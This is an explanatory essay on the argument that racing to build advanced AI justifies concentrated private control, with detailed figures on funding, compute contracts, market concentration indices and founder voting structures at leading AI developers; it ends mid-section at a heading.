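# Private control of advanced AI and the argument that a race to be first justifies it

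## What the race argument claims

A small number of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and small groups of founders and investors fund and control most of those companies. Several of the people in charge regard the technology as dangerous but build it anyway, often giving as a reason that somebody worse or more careless would otherwise build it first. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its AI models should behave, calls the decision to build "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to lead its development. The race argument generalizes this reasoning, holding that a developer's control of the technology and the risks it takes are justified because others would otherwise get to advanced AI first, with worse results.

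### Developers, compute and advanced AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The parameters start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of pieces of text. In later rounds, the developer rewards the model for useful answers and finished tasks.

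Every adjustment takes arithmetic on every parameter, so the total work grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 operations. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months if they ran at full speed throughout, which real chips do not. In the field, "compute" means the chips, the data centres that house them and the running time needed to train a model and then operate it.

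The figure of 10^26 also has legal force. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the state's law applies to any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than that many operations, including later modifications, and puts developers with annual revenues above $500 million in a separate class. A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated because, as chips improve, a company can exceed it and still be far behind the best. "Frontier" here therefore means close to the best models of the day.

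A smaller model would be much cheaper, but it would also be worse, by a fairly predictable amount. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names three ingredients of better performance: training data, computation and improved algorithms. In 2019 several of the company's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and the data it learns from. By then, developers had been increasing the compute in their largest models about tenfold every year. A company that wants the best model must therefore keep buying far more compute than it bought last time, so its research depends on how much money it has.

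Five American-owned developers and several Chinese ones lead the field. OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to a mass public in late 2022. Researchers who had left OpenAI because they doubted its approach to safety founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models under its founder Mark Zuckerberg. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Leading Chinese developers include the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and the e-commerce group Alibaba. They have released many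 of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

These companies are racing to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require a system that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require human-level performance only on most cognitive tasks. They reserve the term superintelligence for much more capable AI, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in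 which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that this had begun across the industry.

### Four meanings of concentration

Critics of the AI companies object to a "concentration" of power, and defenders sometimes accept the word. It can refer to any of these:

- few companies: only a handful of developers can build frontier models;
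- few funders: a handful of investors, lenders and suppliers provide the money and the compute;
- few owners: a handful of people hold most of the economic stake, that is, the shares of a company's value;
- few people with the final say: a handful of people can decide what a company does, however much or little of it they own.

A company can have many competitors and many owners but still depend on one funder and be controlled by one person. Suppose that Tarn, an invented company, is one of thirty AI developers of about equal ability. A single cloud company supplies all of Tarn's chips on credit and could close it down by refusing the next loan. Pension funds own 90 per cent of Tarn on behalf of four million savers. Tarn's founder owns only 4 per cent, but her shares carry extra votes, and she alone picks the directors.

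If the other twenty-nine developers went bankrupt, Tarn would become a monopoly, even though its owners, lender and voting rules had not changed. If the rivals survived and the savers got ordinary votes, the founder would lose her command of the company, but the cloud company would keep its power over it. A remedy for one kind of concentration may do nothing about another. For example, competition law could split a monopoly into ten companies, each with a founder who can't be removed.

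Reporting on the real companies tends to mix these meanings. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, describes a handful of American and Chinese laboratories that dominate AI development, which concerns companies. The same article cites an estimate that the investment boom added $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025, which concerns owners. Its headline refers to Amodei's unease at the "randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies", which concerns who has the final say.

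*Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, besides listing on the stock market, placed another $26 billion of shares privately with seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. One of its funders is therefore also one of its main competitors. The report also cites a Reuters calculation that Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 per cent of the company. That figure gives their share of its value, but voting control depends on the classes of share and the rules for choosing directors.

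### The argument in five premises

People who argue from the race usually state one or two of their reasons and leave the rest to be understood. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever this developer does.
2. Whoever is first gains lasting power, or sets the terms for everybody else.
3. This developer would use that position better than its likely rivals.
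4. Being first takes money and speed that only concentrated private control supplies.
5. If all this holds, it justifies the developer's control and the risks it takes.

Premise 1 claims that advanced AI is technically possible within a short time and that, if this developer stopped, somebody else would do the same work not much later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list these as separate assumptions in their reconstruction of the case for racing. They are right to separate them, because a person could accept that AGI is feasible soon and still doubt that any rival is hurrying towards it. With the words "whatever this developer does", the premise also requires that the developer's own decision to build or stay out makes little difference to whether and when the technology arrives.

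Premise 2 has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, the winner gains an advantage large enough to override all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for this and defined it by the ability to achieve "complete world domination". The argument is that AGI could do most or all of the work that people now do, and that large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic growth and invention. The resulting superiority in wealth and technology would then lead to military superiority. Recursive self-improvement would shorten this sequence, because it could turn a developer's small head start into a large one. On the weak reading, no developer dominates the others, but they have to match the first developer's products, safety practices and prices.

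Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call the weak case a race. They point out that a race has a finishing line, so there is no such thing as a race to the highest national income. If the winner gains no decisive lead, the losers can also catch up in time, which makes losing much less frightening.

Premise 3 requires the developer to be better than whoever would take its place, but not to be wise or good. "Better" can also mean better for a particular party, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish self-interested reasons to race from moral ones. A country may have a selfish reason to race if a rival's victory would threaten it. To show that it morally ought to race, its defenders must show that its victory would be much better for the world. A developer that uses the race argument to justify itself to the public needs the moral version, because most of the people who bear the risk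 are not its shareholders, and many are not its fellow citizens.

Premise 4 also has two steps. The first is that staying at the frontier costs a great deal. Anthropic relies on this when it writes that commercial success pays for its research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. In 2023 it argued that many of the most serious safety problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, so safety researchers cannot study them without access to very large models. The second step is that only concentrated private control can deliver the money and the speed. A defender would add that investors provide money in return for a share of the profits, and that an unconstrained founder decides faster than a ministry or a committee. Anthropic's remarks about cost do not include this second step, and a person can accept the first without it.

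Premises 1 to 4 are about how the world works. Premise 5 is a moral principle that covers both risk and control. The developer exposes people to a danger they did not agree to, and the developer, or the few people who run it, will make choices that bind everyone else. Political philosophers call the right to make binding decisions for others legitimacy, and they distinguish it from the skill of making good decisions. According to premise 5, a good enough outcome supplies that right. The list in *Against racing to AGI* has no counterpart to premises 4 and 5. The paper is mainly about what states should do in their own interest, and the question of whether private founders may decide on everyone's behalf does not come up in the same form for a state.

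### Who the rival is

The "someone worse" in the argument may be another company, another country or anyone careless, and the premises mean different things in each case.

In a race between companies, the rival is another developer, often in the same city and under the same laws. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses this corporate race separately from the military race between nations, although competitive pressure drives both. Premise 3 here becomes a judgement about particular executives and their organisations, and more than one founder has made the argument about another founder.

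Both politicians and developers use the country-against-country version of the argument. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose it, quote President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Zuckerberg's call for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has opposed certain rules on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its contest with China. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

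In the version that sets careful developers against careless ones, the good outcome depends on how a developer trains, tests and restrains its models, not on its nationality. Anthropic's "calculated bet" is an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". In his account, a careful company proves by example that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy them. He says he does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but he adds that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. This form of the argument does not need the strong reading of premise 2, since the company's influence comes from being admired and imitated. It still needs a version of premise 1, because setting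 an example would be a poor reason to start a race that would not otherwise happen.

A speaker can switch between versions of the race argument within a paragraph, but reasons for one version do not necessarily support another. If the danger is that China's government gets advanced AI first, any competent American developer could prevent that by getting it first, so the argument gives OpenAI no reason to beat Anthropic. If the danger is that a careless developer gets it first, a careful laboratory in Hangzhou is an ally against a reckless one in California.

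### Taking part and being in control

An argument for taking part in a race does not by itself justify letting a few people control the result. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, plainly believed in a race and wanted the United States to win it, and in 2024 it recommended that the government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sketches an ideal in which either extremely dangerous systems do not exist or a democratically accountable body controls them.

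A proposal to slow AI development leaves open who should set the pace, just as a proposal to speed it up would. In his September essay, Amodei called for companies and governments to limit the pace of development together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

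Tarn's founder is in this position. Suppose the public accepts that advanced AI is coming, that the first to build it will have great power, and that Tarn would handle that power better than its competitors. This supports Tarn staying at the frontier, but Tarn could do so under directors whom the savers elect, or under a regulator who can halt a training run. To defend her own command of the company, she has to show that Tarn would lose the race if she shared it (premise 4) and that winning well would entitle her to decide for people who never chose her (premise 5).

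## How concentrated the money and the computing power are

The simplest measure of concentration adds up the market shares of the largest few firms. If four bakeries sell 60 per cent of a town's bread, the four-firm share is 60 per cent, whether the four are equal in size or one of them bakes nearly all of it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) picks up that difference by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding:

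HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has 100 per cent of its market, so the index is 100², or 10,000. Tarn and its twenty-nine equal competitors have 3.3 per cent each, so the index for their market is 333. Tarn gets all its chips from one cloud company, so the index for its chip supply is 10,000.

When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, the difference between (a + b)² and a² + b². In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms meets that definition, with an index of 2,000. The agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points.

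### Who supplies the money

A private company usually raises money in rounds, in which it sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. OpenAI's round of March 2026 came to $122 billion. According to Outlook Business (2026), Amazon committed $50 billion of this, while the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Three investors therefore accounted for 90 per cent of the round, and their part of the index works out as follows:

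- Amazon: 50 ÷ 122 = 41.0 per cent, which squared is 1,680
- Nvidia: 30 ÷ 122 = 24.6 per cent, which squared is 605
- SoftBank: the same again, 605

The sum is about 2,890. The remaining $12 billion adds at most 97 points, and fewer if it came from many investors. The comparison with 1,800 is only a rough guide, because regulators use the index to measure concentration among all the sellers in a market, not among the investors in a single funding round. Still, the sum shows that most of the money in what may have been the largest private funding round in Silicon Valley's history depended on the decisions of a few investors.

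Anthropic has raised money from a wider group of investors. Four investment firms led its $65 billion round in May 2026, and cloud companies supplied $15 billion of it, or 23 per cent (The Decoder, 2026). When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it raised $91.6 billion from the public sale, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale alongside the listing, whose buyers included the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, raised another $26 billion. That was 22 per cent of the new money, compared with the 90 per cent that three investors supplied to OpenAI. The listing is good evidence that a leading developer can now raise very large sums from the general public.

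Anthropic filed to go public only after years of support from a narrower circle of investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the company's statement that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Amazon has put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and the two have promised up to $35 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. If the $141.1 billion includes everything they have paid so far, they supplied about 29% of it.

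The developers' investors also overlap. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so looking at one company's investors at a time makes the supply of money seem more varied than it is. If all three lost faith in AI, the two best-known independent developers would lose important backers at the same time. Nvidia alone reported $99 billion of equity investments in August 2026, according to The Information, though that figure covers its holdings in all kinds of companies.

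### Who owns the chips

Universities and governments once owned most of the machines used to train large models. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a doubling is too large for gaps in the sample to explain.

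A company can train frontier models without owning much hardware, and Anthropic rents most of what it uses. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, describes in unusual detail where it gets its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the contracts. The table below shows each supplier's share of the contracts that have a named supplier. It leaves out another $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers for Google-designed chips, because the split between them is unknown.

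| Supplier | Contract, $ billion | Share, per cent | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | 24.5 | 602 |
| SpaceX | 120.5 | 18.3 | 336 |
| Google | 114.5 | 17.4 | 304 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 16.7 | 280 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | 6.8 | 47 |
| Nscale | 44.6 | 6.8 | 46 |
| Lambda | 41.3 | 6.3 | 40 |
| AMD | 20.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Total | 657.0 | 100 | 1,664 |

The four largest suppliers have 77 per cent of the total, but the index is a little below 1,800. Anthropic seems to have spread its orders with some care, and two fairly small cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, have 13 per cent between them.

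Grouping the contracts by chip design instead of by supplier raises the index from 1,664 to about 3,500. Broadcom and Google both supply tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for AI work, while SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda all supply Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). TPUs make up 42 per cent of the orders and Nvidia's chips 38 per cent, with Amazon and AMD far behind. So although Anthropic will pay eight companies, Google and Nvidia designed four-fifths of what it is buying. These figures are rough, because some contracts state a minimum, others a maximum, and Amazon's covers more than one kind of chip. But the difference between the two index values is far too big to come from rounding, and it arises entirely from the choice of what to count as a supplier.

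The disclosed totals have also changed quickly. In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026). By 10 November, it had disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The two sums don't cover the same period, because some of the payments in the second run until 2045. About half of the $900.9 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

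### Why size pays

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Running it for customers costs more with each customer. The average cost of a unit of output is therefore:

average cost = fixed cost ÷ units sold + cost of serving one unit

As sales grow, research compute costs less per dollar of sales. Anthropic's accounts show a large drop. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $1.16 billion and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, used at least $1.20 billion of compute for training, research and its own internal work, or $1.03 for every dollar of sales. A year later that compute cost five times as much, at $5.93 billion or more, but revenue had grown fourteenfold to $16.29 billion, so the cost per dollar of sales fell to 36 cents. The cost of serving customers also fell, from 88 cents per dollar of sales to 15 cents.

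To match Anthropic's research, a newcomer with a tenth of its revenue would have to spend $3.64 on research compute for every dollar it earned, and would need investors willing to cover the gap for years. Anthropic found such investors when it was small, so the gap does not make entry impossible, but a newcomer depends on outside money far more than an established firm does.

The "fixed" cost of building a frontier model depends on what everybody else is spending, so rivalry between the leaders raises the price of joining them. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of earlier research, describes the resulting loop, in which compute gives a company better models, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute.

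The scarcity of chips adds to the advantage. Anthropic told investors that the supply of AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", and that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Anthropic has a motive to say this, because it has to justify very large spending, but it also reports that customers want more than it can serve. Firms that run short can rent capacity at short notice, but at a higher price. The cheapest compute therefore goes to buyers who can commit a great deal of money long in advance. Most of these commitments are binding. For example, if Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's computing power than it agreed to, it must pay the difference.

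This is a gamble even for the largest developers. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027, about twice its revenue in the previous twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to $67 billion a year, so with a little more growth its revenue would cover them. Amodei said in a podcast that if growth came a year late, or ran at five times a year when he had planned for ten, "then you go bankrupt". The largest developers are big enough to make such a bet, but a forecasting error can still ruin one of them, so the market is not yet settled.

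### Investment that comes back as rent

A developer that can't pay for computing power in advance can ask the cloud company selling it to invest. In return, the developer promises to rent the company's machines, so some of the investment comes back to the company as revenue. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia together pledged up to $15 billion to Anthropic, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Sometimes the investor instead provides cloud credits, which the developer can spend only on the investor's service.

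In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, part of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff were concerned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, leave other companies short of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor's business. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law.

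Critics call these arrangements circular, which is partly true. Amazon and Google have invested or promised about $76 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to pay them at least $224.5 billion. Even if Anthropic used all of the investment to pay them, it would cover only about a third of that sum, so most of the money has to come from customers or other investors. Amazon and Google also get shares in Anthropic and a buyer committed to using their machines into the 2030s.

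Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees by selling Claude to their cloud customers. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. All three companies own part of Anthropic, supply it with computing power, and build or sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own products.

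Chip suppliers have even begun to guarantee their customers' debts. Under a $63 billion arrangement announced in October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune, the equipment is sold if Anthropic stops paying. If the sale raises less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom makes up the shortfall to that level. If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion.

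Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments, through notes that Broadcom can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes at 15 per cent below the market price. A chip supplier is in effect deciding which developer banks will lend to, which gives it some of the power of an investor even before it owns a share. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, pointed out that such guarantees can protect each lender while concentrating the risk in the financial system as a whole.

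### Renting from a rival

Elon Musk's SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic, although Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026. Three months later, Anthropic agreed to use the full capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's Memphis data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Under several later amendments, the price is due to rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

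Anthropic now needs SpaceX's computing power, and SpaceX needs Anthropic's payments. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg's source identified it as Anthropic. Those payments partly fund SpaceX's training of Grok, a direct competitor of Claude. The widely quoted total of $120.5 billion is a maximum, because from early 2027 either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then leave if it found cheaper chips, and Musk could take back a large part of a competitor's computing power.

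SpaceX had spare computing capacity and chose to rent it to a rival rather than withhold it. The deal shows that developers do not always hoard chips to keep them from one another. It also means that refusing to deal with a rival is expensive for both sides, and that a founder who describes another laboratory as dangerous may still be paying for part of its work or relying partly on its money.

### Competition between the products

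None of this shows that customers lack a choice, and no single seller has taken over the market for the most capable models. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that this market tends towards a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve everyone more cheaply than several could, because the fixed costs are so high. They also warned that a leading developer or its suppliers might extend their power into neighbouring markets. In the three years since, costs have risen as they expected.

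Anthropic is the best counterexample, because customers have switched between it and its rivals faster than a monopolist's customers usually do. It had $41 million of revenue in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its sales overtook OpenAI's in the spring of 2026. Its quarterly growth then fell from about 140 per cent to about 45 per cent. Thezvi thinks that it struggled over the summer against OpenAI, whose new GPT-6 Astra model impressed users. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had told investors that its growth had picked up after Astra's launch and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Google, Meta and SpaceX have other businesses to pay for their models.

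Prices have also been falling. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical work. OpenAI has lowered the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might do so again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). These figures come from the sellers, so an independent measure of the price of a given level of ability would be better evidence.

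The cuts do not show how strong the competition is. Anthropic attributes its reductions to both lower prices and better efficiency, and says that it made them "while preserving our margins". After the cost of serving customers, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year before. Strong competition would normally lower that figure. But a company with huge research costs has to charge well above the cost of serving each customer to recover them, and Anthropic still made an operating loss over those six months. An 85 per cent margin is compatible with a comfortable lead, a temporary shortage of chips, or a fair return on an expensive and risky investment.

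Followers can also avoid some of the leaders' costs by learning from their finished models. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint notes that these probably include other laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. Open-weight models make imitation even cheaper. But the lower cost of imitating frontier models is little evidence of how many companies can afford to develop more advanced ones.

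The supply of money and chips can be highly concentrated even when the products compete hard. Marciniak points out that several models may be on sale and still depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A company can also profit from a rival's success. If a customer leaves Google's Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale but earns money from renting out the chips that run Claude, and its shares in Anthropic may gain value. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and will do reasonably well if either comes first.

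These backers have less formal power than their money would suggest. Most of Anthropic's strategic partners hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Their influence comes from their supply contracts, since a supplier may be able to prevent a training run by withholding chips. Anthropic told investors that its business could suffer if a supplier cut off its compute or raised the price.

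## Who owns the leading developers and who holds the votes

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors choose its chief executive. If every share carried one vote, the owners of most shares could together replace the management. Outside investors can't do this at any of the five leading American developers. One founder or a group of founders holds most of the votes at Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, Musk's SpaceX and Anthropic, while a non-profit foundation chooses OpenAI's directors.

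### How a small stake becomes a majority

A supervoting share carries more votes than an ordinary share, although its claim on the company's profits is usually the same. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction x of all the shares, that each of hers has ten votes, and that everyone else's have one. Her part of the vote is:

10x ÷ (10x + 1 − x) = 10x ÷ (1 + 9x)

A shareholder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, has a majority of the votes once she owns more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 per cent. If the company has 1,100 shares, she needs 101, which give her 1,010 votes against 999. With 20 per cent of the shares, she would have about 71 per cent of the votes.

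If a founder's shares carry k votes each and all other shares carry one, she needs just over 1 ÷ (k + 1) of the company to outvote everyone else. Tarn's founder owns only 4 per cent, so ten votes a share would give her 29 per cent of the vote. She would need more than 24 votes a share for a majority.

Non-voting shares let a founder keep control with an even smaller stake, because they raise money without adding votes against the founder. Suppose half of a company's shares carry no vote, the founder's shares carry ten votes each, and the rest carry one. The founder then needs just over 4.5 per cent of all the shares to hold a majority of the votes.

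Multiple share classes used to be fairly rare. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41 per cent had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Among the technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

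### Ten-vote shares at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg owned between 13 and 14 per cent of Meta in early 2025, nearly all of it in shares that carry ten votes each. Other shares carry one vote, so a 13.6 per cent stake gives him about 61 per cent of the votes, close to the figure Meta reported to its shareholders that year. He is both chairman and chief executive, and he has enough votes to elect the whole board that supervises him.

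Alphabet has shares with ten votes, shares with one vote and a large class with no vote. In early 2025 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held roughly 52 per cent of the votes with about 6 per cent of the stock. Neither has a majority alone, but together they could replace the board and so remove the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no outside shareholders, so whoever controls Alphabet also controls Google DeepMind.

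Musk controls SpaceX, and therefore xAI, through both a large shareholding and shares that carry extra votes. SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 describes Class A shares, which the public buys and which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. The two classes vote together on most matters, and press reports put Musk's share of the combined vote at about 85 per cent. Even with ten votes a share, he would need at least 36 per cent of all shares to reach that figure, and more if other people also held Class B shares.

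Musk's second source of control is that Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board. He picks those directors as long as he has most of the votes within Class B, however small that class becomes. If Class B shrank to 4 per cent of the company and Musk owned three quarters of that class, he would have 3 per cent of SpaceX and 22 per cent of the combined vote, but he would still choose most of the directors. Zuckerberg would lose his voting majority at Meta long before his stake fell to 3 per cent.

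Shareholders who think directors have harmed a company can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum holding of up to 3 per cent of the shares for bringing such a suit. SpaceX's offer price valued it at about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, shareholders would need about $53 billion of stock to sue if SpaceX set the full 3 per cent minimum.

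### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the company prepared to go public. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give them extra votes to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. By September, the company was asking its shareholders to approve collective voting control for the seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had given its three founders just under half the votes through a similar special class of shares in 2020.

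Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November, so the new structure is now in force. It has five classes, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out from the amended prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Votes on general matters | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
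| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | 50.1 per cent, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but its single share elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

A founder with ten-vote shares loses voting power when she sells some of them or when the company issues new ones. Class F avoids both problems because it is a single share whose votes rise with those of Class A. If all the Class A shares together have V votes, the F share has V × 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 1.004V. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the F share's votes would also double.

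The founders also vote their own Class A stock. Financial Express lists about 240 million shares for each of them after the offering, or 3.2 per cent of the class. Since Class A has 49.9 per cent of the votes, each founder's personal holding is worth 1.6 per cent of the total. If all seven vote together, they have:

- Class A: 7 × 3.2 per cent × 0.499 = 11.2 per cent of the votes
- Class F: 50.1 per cent
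- Total: 61.3 per cent

The 3.2 per cent figure seems to date from before Anthropic enlarged the offering from a planned 825 million shares to the final 1,127 million it reported. The larger offering probably reduces each founder's stake to about 3.1 per cent of Class A, and the seven founders' combined share of the votes to 60.9 per cent. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, and together these account for all the shares that existing shareholders sold in the offering, so no other insider sold any.

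The founders hold 22 per cent of Class A stock but a smaller share of the whole company, because partners such as Amazon and Google hold so much Class N stock. The shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies roughly 13.3 billion shares. The founders own 1.67 billion of these, or 13 per cent. If the total includes shares that staff options and similar rights could create, their stake falls to about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Reuters calculated.

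Outside investors get far less influence for their money. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, compared with about $139 billion for the seven founders combined, but their Class N stock carries no votes. The investors who bought $93.5 billion of shares in the public offering received about 7 per cent of the votes. Anthropic also put about 5 per cent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as non-voting shares. If Amazon sold its Class N stock to an unrelated buyer, the shares would convert to Class A and gain votes. That would dilute the voting power of the other Class A holders, but the F share would keep its 50.1 per cent of the votes.

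### How seven founders cast one vote

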